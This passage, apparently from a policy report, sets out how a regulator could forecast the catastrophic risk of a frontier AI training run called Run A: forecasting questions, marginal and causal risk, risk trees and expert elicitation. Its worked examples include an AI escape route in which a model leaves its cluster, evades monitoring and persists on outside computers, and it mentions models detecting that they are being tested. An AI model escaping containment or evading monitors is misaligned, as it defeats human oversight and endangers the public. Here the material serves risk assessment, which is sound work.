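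A mixed team, closer to a Level 3 earthquake study, would put forecasters and domain experts together under one named integrator. The experts would challenge the developer's claims, the forecasters would press for probabilities and past frequencies, and a separate panel would watch the process. The integrator would sign the estimate and defend it in public. This would take time and money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that cost and effort rise most between Level 2 and Level 3. It would also be harder to support the team's estimate with any one person's forecasting record, because the estimate would come out of a joint discussion. A seismic study is meant to stay valid for a long time, but the first checkpoint from Run A could make the estimate obsolete, so the regulator would need a standing team that could revise it during the run.

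A government that cares most about accountability could make the regulator's staff the estimators and use forecasters and experts as advisers. The public would then know whom to blame, but would lose protection against officials who adjust the estimate to suit a decision they have already made. Publishing the estimate before the decision, with the advisers' figures beside it, would restore some of that protection.

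Scenario writers and underwriters are best used to supplement one of these teams, by suggesting disasters it hadn't considered and estimating how much damage each would do. An expert board could also review the team's work and keep a veto, but that would add another body that can delay a run without explaining how dangerous it thinks the run is.

For a run as far beyond previous experience as Run A, the mixed team seems best, because the errors most likely to matter are technical ones that forecasters alone would miss. A routine run with a well-understood model might need only a few forecasters and a reviewer. Budnitz and colleagues scaled their studies in the same way, and suggested that review should take up 10% to 20% of the effort even in a modest study. The developer would probably pay in either case, as the owners of nuclear plants do, so the regulator should choose the people, and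 their fee should not depend on their estimate.

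## Writing the question the forecasters answer

The team estimating the risk of Run A must first agree on what event it is estimating. If the regulator asks "Will Run A lead to a catastrophe?", one forecaster may picture 50 deaths within a year and another a million deaths by 2100. The first might answer 2% and the second 0.1%, even though they agree about how dangerous the model is. The average of their answers would not be the probability of any particular event.

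A usable question can resolve, meaning that people can later settle whether the event happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), turned dozens of experts' loosely worded worries into such questions. One expert worried about an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The final question added a deadline of 2050, a one-year window for the damage, and a condition that later analyses not blame the incident entirely on human error or malice. The question writers looked for cases in which a draft would resolve the wrong way and considered how much detail forecasters would have to keep in mind.

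### The five parts of a question

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using such forecasts to trigger regulation and lists five things that every question must specify. Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market, where traders' money depends on the wording.

| Part | Abaluck's example | Run A |
|---|---|---|
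| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The developer starts Run A by March 1, 2027, with the safeguards in its application in place |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | One event, or a connected series, kills at least 10,000 people |
| Time limit | June 1, 2029 | December 31, 2029 |
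| Population | Anywhere in the world | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 is a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor | The deaths would not have happened without Run A's model or a copy of it |

The condition has to name the safeguards because they can change the answer severalfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against users who trick models into giving dangerous help, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

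For Run A, forecasters assume that the safeguards are in place at the start, but not that the developer keeps them running. If a breach of the safety plan cancelled the question, forecasters could ignore the chance that the developer turns off a slow monitoring program in the third month.

The severity threshold needs a rule for grouping deaths. Forty unrelated attacks that each kill 300 people would cause 12,000 deaths, but none would be a catastrophe under the definition in the table. If the same stolen copy of the model made all forty possible, the judges might call them a connected series. The question writer should settle cases like this in advance.

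The estimated risk depends on the question's deadline. A run with a steady risk of 0.05% a year would be under a 0.1% limit with a one-year deadline but over it with a five-year deadline. A deadline at the end of the four-month run would also exclude the harm caused by an attacker who steals the weights in the last week and uses them a year later.

A national regulator should count deaths worldwide, not only those in its own country. Suppose the country has 5% of the world's population and a pandemic kills 100,000 people, spread evenly. Only 5,000 of them would be in that country, so a count of domestic deaths would fall below the threshold.

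The causal role is the hardest part of the question to specify. Suppose a terrorist uses Run A's model to plan an attack but would have managed with a rival's model. The attack would count under Abaluck's wording, because Run A's model was a substantial contributing factor. But it would not count towards the risk added by Run A, because the deaths would have happened anyway. For their question about human extinction, McCaslin and colleagues took a middle position and included events that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the preceding year.

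With all five parts in place, the question for Run A reads:

> If the developer starts Run A by March 1, 2027, with the safeguards in its application in place, what is the probability that, by December 31, 2029, one event or connected series of events kills at least 10,000 people anywhere in the world who would not have died without the model from Run A or a copy of it?

The regulator should also name the people who will judge disputed cases and say how sure they must be. It might never be possible to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model was necessary to an attack, so the balance of probabilities is probably a better standard.

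### How much risk the run adds

The regulator also needs to know how likely a catastrophe is if it refuses the run. Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2029 at 1.5% with Run A and 0.9% without it. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.6 percentage points, or about one extra catastrophe for every 167 such runs approved.

Forecasters can't get both of these numbers from the question in the previous section. Without Run A, its model would not exist, so the chance of that model causing a catastrophe would be zero by definition. To make the comparison, the forecasters need an outcome that could happen with or without Run A, such as a catastrophe of the same size caused by any company's AI model.

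The subtraction also accounts for disasters that the run prevents. A model good at finding software flaws could help defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. Suppose there is a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe that happens only if Run A goes ahead, and a 0.2% chance of one that happens only if it doesn't. The marginal risk is 0.6 percentage points, whereas the answer to a question about deaths caused by Run A's model would be 0.8%.

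Forecasters need to estimate the risk both with and without the run, because a general forecast already includes the chance that the run happens. If the risk is 1.5% with the run and 0.9% without it, and the regulator is equally likely to approve or refuse, the general forecast is 1.2%. Subtracting that from 1.5% gives a marginal risk of 0.3 percentage points, half the true figure of 0.6.

The Forecasting Research Institute survey has a mild form of this problem. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The question covered such epidemics whether or not AI played a part. But the 0.3% was a general forecast that already included some chance of AI reaching that level, so the gap of 1.2 points probably understates how much the experts thought the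 capability mattered.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also estimates the risk added by a change in capability. It uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would change if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The regulator could use a similar calculation to turn test results for Run A's model into a difference in risk.

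### When rivals would train the model anyway

A developer can argue that refusing its run would achieve little because a competitor will soon train a similar model. This may be true of each company, but a regulator that relies on it may underestimate the combined risk of their runs. Suppose three companies are ready to train comparable models, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.3% if none does, 1.3% if one does, 1.4% if two do and 1.5% if all three do. Each company can truthfully say that its own run adds only 0.1 percentage points if the other two go ahead. Together, the three runs add 1.2 points, four times the 0.3 points the regulator would get by adding up the companies' figures.

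The regulator should therefore ask for a third probability, the chance of catastrophe if no company trains a model at this level before the deadline. If all three companies are under its authority, the regulator can use this probability to judge what a common rule could achieve. If two of them are abroad, the forecasters also have to judge how the foreign companies would respond to a refusal. Those companies might slow down because the race has eased, or speed up to take the lead.

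The marginal risk of a run is above zero even if a rival is certain to catch up. If a model at this level brings a 0.04% chance of catastrophe each month, and Run A produces one six months before anybody else would, those six months add about 0.24 percentage points of risk. Defenders would also have six fewer months to prepare.

### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Forecasters who learn that a regulator approved Run A should lower their estimate of its danger, because regulators tend to refuse runs that look dangerous. The approval is evidence about the run, but it doesn't make the run safer. A forecast conditional on approval mixes this evidence with the effect of going ahead with the run, and the regulator needs only the effect.

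Statisticians write the conditional probability of a catastrophe C given a run R as P(C | R), and the probability if someone makes the run happen as P(C | do(R)). Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer and thinner and smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

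The gap could be large for Run A. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the cluster's containment is sound and a 20% chance that it is flawed. The run has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the containment is sound and a 2% chance if it is flawed. The regulator will inspect the cluster, and it approves 90% of sound designs and 10% of flawed ones.

- If the run goes ahead whatever the inspectors find, the risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%.
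- Among runs that the regulator approves, about 97% have sound containment, so the conditional forecast is about 0.15%.

The 0.15% was correct only because the forecasters expected the regulator to inspect. If the regulator sees that figure, concludes that the run is fairly safe and skips the inspection, it accepts a risk of 0.48%.

The error can also go the other way and overstate the risk of a run. A government that dislikes regulation might approve more training runs and also spend less on detecting epidemics. Catastrophes would then be more common after approvals, partly for reasons unrelated to the runs. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a similar case, in which the survival of North Korea's leader affects both who wins an American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. A forecast of an attack if one candidate wins is then little evidence of what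 electing that candidate would cause.

Much of the debate about this problem concerns futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions by letting people bet on the results of each option. Dynomight argues that the problem remains even when the bets determine the decision. In his example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organisers flip only the coin whose contracts cost more and refund the bets on the other.

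Coin A is the better choice, but a bettor should pay more for coin B, because if other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the bettor will get a refund. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey ran on this example. The nature of coin B became public a day before betting closed, and before then bettors priced B far above A.

Hanson agrees that such prices would be a bad guide to decisions. He says the bias arises only when the decision-maker uses information that appeared after people made their forecasts. *Decision Selection Bias*, an earlier post on his blog, gives an example in which the bias makes keeping a chief executive look right when the company should dismiss them. The example is a deliberate worst case, and the problem is rare when the post varies the assumptions.

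Hanson's account is more useful for Run A than the dispute over how serious the flaw is, because the regulator controls the order of events. In the containment example, the regulator should finish the inspection before the forecasters give their final answer.

### Asking what the decision would cause

The regulator can give the forecasters everything it knows, including the inspectors' doubts and any private assurances from the developer, then decide as soon as they report. The forecasters can learn nothing new about the run from a decision based only on evidence they have already seen. These steps probably won't remove the bias completely, since officials may have motives they don't write down.

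The wording can deal with much of what is left. Instead of "if the regulator approves Run A", the question can begin as follows:

> Suppose that the regulator decides by drawing lots, without considering any evidence, and the draw permits Run A.

A second question uses the same wording, except that the draw forbids the run until the deadline. The forecasters still use all their evidence about the cluster and the model, but they can't treat the permission as a sign of safety. In the containment example, they would answer 0.48% if they had not seen the inspection results.

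Both versions have to describe the decision in detail. Abaluck accepts that such causal forecasts are more relevant to decisions than ordinary conditional ones, but points out that they depend heavily on exactly what the regulator does. A three-month delay, a ban until 2030, and a refusal that let the developer split the work into several smaller runs would all have different effects.

FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasting tools, provides a separate function for choices the user controls, described in its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. The function forecasts the outcome of each option under stated assumptions about the intervention. Elsewhere FutureSearch warns that it takes skill to write a pair of ordinary conditional questions whose answers mostly reflect causation, and that mistakes are easy to make. The regulator should therefore ask forecasters to explain why their two answers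 differ, because anyone who mentions that approved developers tend to be careful has misunderstood the question.

A government could also actually refuse some training runs at random. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone ahead. That would be safer than randomly approving runs that the regulator wanted to refuse, though the developers whose runs were rejected would probably object. Forecasters could then estimate the risk in cases where a run was refused at random. But this helps only with the forecast of what happens without a run, and catastrophes are so rare that a few random refusals would provide almost no useful data.

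### Separate kinds of catastrophe

Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and loss of control require different expertise to assess, so it makes sense to write a separate question for each. The earlier estimates for these three routes, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, came to about 1%, assuming the routes were independent. But if 0.15 percentage points of the loss-of-control estimate comes from cases where an escaped model carries out a cyberattack, adding the three estimates counts those cases twice. The correct total would then be 0.85%, assuming no other overlaps.

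For two kinds of event, the rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). If the cyberattack and the loss of control were independent, the chance of both would be 0.5% × 0.2%, or 0.001%, and subtracting it would hardly change the total. Here the chance of both is 150 times larger because a single chain of events produces both.

If the regulator doesn't know how the risks overlap, it can say only that the total lies between the largest single probability and the sum, here between 0.5% and 1%. Abaluck wants a rule for combining several risks set in advance, and suggests using the largest probability as one option. That is easy to check, but it is the lowest total consistent with the forecasters' answers. It would be correct only if every pathogen and loss-of-control catastrophe were also a cyberattack catastrophe.

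One solution is to assign each catastrophe to exactly one category. For example, any catastrophe in which people had lost control of the model could count as loss of control, whatever means the model used. The other two categories would then cover only attacks that people directed, and the three probabilities could be added.

McCaslin and colleagues used a more thorough method for four intermediate events, asking superforecasters for the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of the events happening or not happening. Exactly one combination must occur, so each person's probabilities had to sum to 100%. The same method would give eight combinations for the three kinds of catastrophe in Run A, and the total risk would be 100% minus the probability that none occurs.

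That is a lot of work when most of the probabilities are tiny, and the format may affect the answers. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25% in the main survey and 0.94% in the survey on combinations some months later. Most of the increase came from one person, whose estimate rose from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the change was caused by news in the meantime or by the exercise.

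Separate questions can also make the total too low. If a single campaign kills 6,000 people with a pathogen and 6,000 by disabling hospitals, neither part reaches 10,000 deaths. So the regulator should also ask about a catastrophe of any kind, and have the forecasters explain any difference between that answer and the total from the separate questions.

### Choosing intermediate questions

Forecasters can also answer questions about earlier events that would change their estimate, such as test results from the first checkpoint of Run A. There are far more such questions than any team could consider, and FRI's conditional trees are a way to find the most useful ones. Each tree starts with a possible early event, branches according to whether it happens, and ends with a revised probability of the final outcome on each branch.

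To build the trees, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change their minds. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's view, but people still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable ones. The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews and filtered them partly by using quick forecasts, which took the superforecasters about a minute each. In the main survey, eight superforecasters spent roughly 20 minutes on each remaining question.

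The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to change their estimate. If *U* is the final outcome and *c* is the intermediate event, it is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the estimate moves further. To compare people who start from different probabilities, the researchers divided the result by its maximum, the value of learning for certain whether *U* will happen. For a starting probability p, that maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

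For Run A, suppose the forecasters start with a risk estimate of 1%. They see a 20% chance that the first checkpoint can break into well-defended systems without help, which would raise their estimate to 3%. A failure would lower it to 0.5%. This question scores about 7% of the maximum. Now suppose the question is whether the model will seize control of a power grid. The forecasters see a 0.1% chance of this, which would raise their estimate to 50%. This question scores only about 3%, because the answer will almost certainly be no, and a no would barely change their estimate. The checkpoint question is better, even though a yes would raise the estimate much less.

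In FRI's study, the interview-derived questions that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question overall was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the global response would then be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best platform question scored 0.28%.

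With only eight forecasters, one person could change a ranking. The second-highest score went to a question about AI systems cutting off many people's access to money, voting, travel or other essentials. That score came mainly from one forecaster who thought the event 0.5% likely but would have raised their extinction estimate a hundredfold if it happened. The comparison also favoured the interview method, because the researchers had already filtered their own questions partly for informativeness but chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. The scores depend on how forecasters expect to change their minds, and FRI suggests checking those expectations when the first questions resolve in 2030.

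A question's score also depends on who answers it. A question about whether any highly capable AI system would be demonstrably aligned by 2070 scored 14.7% among the six experts who answered it and 0.4% among the superforecasters. The experts tended to value questions about alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. A mixed team for Run A should score the candidate questions separately for each group, or it may leave out the evidence that one group would find most persuasive.

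Some useful intermediate questions come from experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. A regulator with this forecast in advance would know roughly how much such a result should change its estimate of the risk.

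McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal, so a question can be informative even if the event it describes causes no harm. For example, an engineer's public resignation over Run A's containment might double the forecasters' estimate, but persuading the engineer to stay quiet would not make the cluster safer.

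## Gathering the evidence and drawing out expert judgements

Once the questions about Run A are settled, the regulator has to give evidence to the panel, the mixed team of forecasters and domain experts under a named integrator. Panel members need to see the same evidence, and each needs to form an estimate before the most senior or most talkative person sways the rest.

### The evidence file

The file for Run A should contain capability and safeguard test results, records of past incidents, the developer's safety case, and a critic's reply to it.

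Capability tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues regard benchmarks as useful for showing that a model has a capability, but as a poor guide to how likely anybody is to misuse that capability or how much harm would follow. Workshop participants also worried that models now reach the top of the scale on many benchmarks, that a model may detect that it is being tested, and that developers report too little, in formats nobody can compare.

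Because Run A's capability results all come from the previous model, the panel also needs the developer's forecast of how much the new model will improve on it, and a record of how the developer's earlier forecasts turned out. For each test, the developer should disclose how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were switched off.

Safeguard tests can look more reassuring than they are. Suppose skilled attackers make 60 separate attempts to break out of the cluster and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the attackers would fail every time in about 5% of such tests (0.95 to the power of 60). The result suggests the containment isn't very weak, but it can't show that the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000. It also covers only methods the attackers thought of.

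Incident records cover what has happened outside the laboratory, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But many failures never become public, and published reports often leave out what the AI system did. Databases of software flaws, for example, typically don't record whether AI played a part. In aviation, companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators, so NASA runs a reporting system. The workshop participants wanted a similar independent body for AI.

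The panel should read the developer's safety case alongside the best objections to it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends that a blue team try to assess a catastrophic risk objectively while a red team tries to demonstrate that the danger is real, and that the two teams repeatedly criticise each other's work. In Run A the developer is arguing for permission, so the panel has to act as the blue team and the critic as the red team. The critic needs access to the same test results as the developer's reviewers. The workshop participants added that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it has also provided services to.

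Finally, the file needs to list the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for each assumption and how confident people are in it. The panel can then see which estimates new evidence undermines. Most participants thought that important new evidence should trigger an update, regardless of the schedule. For Run A, that evidence might be the first checkpoint's test results, a successful escape at another company, or a change to the monitoring software.

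### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

A risk model connects the evidence to the final estimate by setting out the events that would lead to a catastrophe and giving each one a probability. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale study to use fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and branches forward to the possible outcomes.

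The risk through a single route is

P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened.

One route in Run A has four steps. The model finds a way out of the cluster, gets past the monitoring system, keeps a foothold on outside computers, and causes at least 10,000 deaths. If the panel gives each step 10%, the risk through this route is 0.01%, a tenth of the regulator's limit. The breakdown also shows which experts to ask about each step. A containment engineer can help with the first, and people who defend large networks with the third.

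A nuclear engineer can list a reactor's components and look up how often each one fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI model doesn't divide into components like this, and that it can fail in ways its designers never considered. In the paper's method, assessors begin with a structured list of the system's features, including its capabilities, specialist knowledge and what it has access to. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, then work back from the harms to the features that would make them possible. Working in both directions should reveal some routes to harm that a list of familiar scenarios would miss.

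Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity, often an order of magnitude wide, because there is too little history to support exact figures. Their workbook then combines the bands into a report card for the whole system. Bands fairly express how little anybody knows, but they can leave a regulator without an answer. If the assessors put the risk of Run A between 0.03% and 0.3%, somebody still has to choose a single number to compare with the 0.1% limit, because the limit falls inside the band.

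### From benchmark scores to risk

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to connect benchmark scores to the probabilities in a risk model. In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts first choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. They use historical data to estimate how often such attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then judge how a given benchmark score would change each figure.

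SaferAI has applied the method to cyberattacks, using the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. AI could increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. These effects multiply. In an invented example, 100 groups each make two attacks a year, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success causes $5 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. With a more capable model available, there might be 150 groups making three attacks each, with a 2% success rate and $6 million of damage per success. The expected damage would then be $54 million a year, more than five times as much, although no factor has more than doubled.

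Each expert gives a range, which SaferAI turns into a probability distribution. A computer then draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times to find the range of plausible totals. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertainty about each step affects the result.

The method's weak point is inferring real-world risk from a benchmark score. A benchmark measures performance under controlled conditions, but a real attack involves defenders who respond, targets that differ, and many steps that depend on people, so experts have to judge how well the score carries over. The method also suits frequent attacks that cause financial losses better than it suits Run A, where the regulator wants the chance of one event that kills 10,000 people and there is little historical data to start from.

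### Correlated steps and missing routes

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer if the panel estimates each step separately and overlooks a possible common cause. Jackson and colleagues think an AI model's capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Most current risk models still treat the steps as independent.

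The error can be large. In the four-step route for Run A, suppose the new model has a 90% chance of being moderately capable and a 10% chance of being exceptionally capable.

| Step | Moderately capable model | Exceptionally capable model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a way out of the cluster | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Gets past the monitoring | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Keeps a foothold outside | 5% | 55% | 10% |
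| Causes at least 10,000 deaths | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All four steps | 0.00125% | 1.66% | 0.17% |

The correct figure is 0.17%, which is above the regulator's limit, while multiplying the four averages gives only 0.01%. Almost all of the risk comes from the 10% chance that the model is exceptionally capable, because it would then be good at all three difficult steps.

The panel can avoid this mistake by asking about each step in order and reminding experts to assume the earlier ones have happened. An expert who assumes the model has escaped from a well-built cluster should expect it to be good at evading monitors too. A Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors in a risk with arrows showing which ones influence others, can handle the problem more formally. But the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. A yes-or-no event that depends on five other such events needs 32 estimates,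 and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't represent loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

A risk model can also give too low an estimate because it leaves out a route to harm. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15, because one form of lithium that they had left out of their calculation supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues note that the designers were skilled scientists who were working with a well-understood theory and knew that the stakes were high.

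Workshop participants suspected that many current methods for estimating AI risk give something close to a lower bound, because they cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can still help a regulator compare two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a run safe. If the routes in the Run A model add up to 0.04%, and the panel thinks they cover between a quarter and a half of the true risk, the implied total is between 0.08% and 0.16%. Nobody has an objective way to decide what share of the risk a set of scenarios covers.

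### What risk modellers disagree about

The workshop left most of its questions open. Participants did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, so two teams that model the same scenario may produce results that are hard to compare. They also disagreed about how much detail to include. A longer chain of events can capture more of what might happen, but every extra step needs its own estimate, and when data are poor the added detail may make the model look more precise than it is.

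Most risk models also describe one attack against one set of defences at a single moment, but in practice attackers and defenders may change their methods within hours. Modellers could represent these responses, which would require many more uncertain figures, or keep the models simple and replace them often. Participants feared that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

Validating a model of AI catastrophes is harder still, because it can't be checked against past catastrophes the way an insurer checks a flood model against flood records. Modellers can partly make up for this by varying each input to see how much the estimate changes. They can also test individual steps, for instance by having novice hackers attempt a task with and without an AI model and comparing the results with the assumptions in the risk model.

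Participants broadly expected to need several risk models built on different assumptions. Similar results would be a reason for more confidence, and differences would show which assumptions matter most. For example, two models' estimates of the damage from cyberattacks might differ tenfold, while both models still rank the same safeguard first. That would help the regulator choose conditions for Run A, but not decide whether the risk is below 0.1%.

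Jackson and colleagues discuss at length SaferAI's method and a rival method based on Bayesian networks. Members of their team helped develop both, so their discussion is not an independent assessment of either.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a careful risk model or safety case might contain a mistake, and for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake can matter more than the result. Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion has really estimated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability of the catastrophe, X, is

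P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the developer's safety case puts the risk of Run A at one in a million. The panel thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developer improved its calculation and claimed one in a billion, the answer would hardly change.

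To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates elsewhere. One analysis of medical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Even though patients' lives depend on correct drug doses, hospital staff get them wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

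An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model of the particular case is wrong, or its calculation contains a mistake. For Run A, the panel might be 95% confident in the theory of how reinforcement learning shapes behaviour. If that theory is right, the panel might be 90% confident that the developer has modelled the cluster adequately, and 99% confident in the arithmetic. Multiplying these gives about an 85% chance that the argument is sound.

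The hardest figure to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Suppose the risk model gives 0.04% and has a 15% chance of being flawed. If the risk in the flawed case is 0.1%, the total is about 0.05%; if it is 0.5%, the total is about 0.11%; and if it is 5%, the total is about 0.8%. The decision on Run A could therefore depend on a number that the safety case does nothing to support. The panel should at least write this number down and discuss it.

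The safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle collider, shows how easily the chance of error can exceed the stated risk. One influential paper put the danger from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the broader argument from cosmic rays, which was pivotal in the collider's safety assessment and which CERN's physicists also used later. This argument is that the Earth's survival of natural collisions is evidence that they are harmless. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for the gap, the two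 researchers put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw had not hidden a danger.

When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues give this reply to the objection that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. The correction therefore matters most when a developer claims a tiny risk. If the estimate in the safety case for Run A were 5%, a flaw might well mean that the true risk is lower.

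An AI model that escapes and attacks computers has a plausible way to cause harm, whereas there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. This difference answers another objection, that the reasoning would forbid everything because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe.

Developers can reduce the doubt by giving a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. For Run A, the developer might argue that the model can't escape, and separately that it couldn't do much damage if it did. But both arguments could fail together if the model is far more capable than expected, just as the steps in the risk model could.

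The panel must not correct for the same problem twice. A missing route is one kind of flaw, so a panel that has already added an allowance for missing routes should leave them out of the second term. Forecasters who give their own overall probability of a catastrophe should already have considered that the safety case may be wrong, so the regulator shouldn't adjust their answers for that.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

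Many of these figures, from the chance of evading a monitor to the risk if an argument is flawed, have to come from people's judgement. If the regulator had the panel discuss them as a group, members might defer to the most senior person or settle around the first number mentioned. The Delphi method avoids some of this by having experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

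The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds an open discussion between the two rounds. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues trace it to requests from the Australian government for better decisions on biosecurity. Researchers later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

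Before the first round, the organisers recruit people with varied backgrounds, because reputation is a poor predictor of who will judge well. They also check that everyone understands the questions. A facilitator runs the process. The guide recommends asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day to avoid tiring participants.

In Round 1, each person investigates the questions alone and answers in private, which prevents groupthink and deference. For the probability of a single event, people give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then their best guess. Thinking about the extremes first makes them consider evidence on both sides. If they gave their best guess first, they would tend to anchor on it and set the limits too close to it.

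For other quantities, people also say how confident they are that the truth lies between their limits, because experts often make such ranges too narrow. The analyst then converts everyone's range to the same level of confidence, usually 80%. For the lower limit, the formula is

adjusted limit = best guess − (best guess − stated limit) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

An expert might estimate that the monitor in Run A would miss 4 of 100 serious escape attempts, and be 50% confident that the number is between 2 and 9. The adjusted lower limit is 4 − 2 × 1.6 = 0.8, and the adjusted upper limit is 4 + 5 × 1.6 = 12. The expert can object if these limits look wrong.

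Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background data until after Round 1, because people can anchor on that too. The panel for Run A can't hold back everything, because nobody could estimate the risk of a run they knew nothing about. As a compromise, members could have the test results from the start but see the developer's and the critic's probabilities only after giving their own.

The facilitator next shows everyone the anonymous answers and asks people at both ends of the range to explain their reasoning. The group discusses the answers to clear up misunderstandings, share evidence and test arguments, but nobody has to agree. The discussion also reduces differences in how people read the same words, and their tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already think.

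In Round 2, everyone answers again in private, so members can change their minds without embarrassment or keep an unpopular view without having to defend it to the group. The analyst then combines the answers with a formula.

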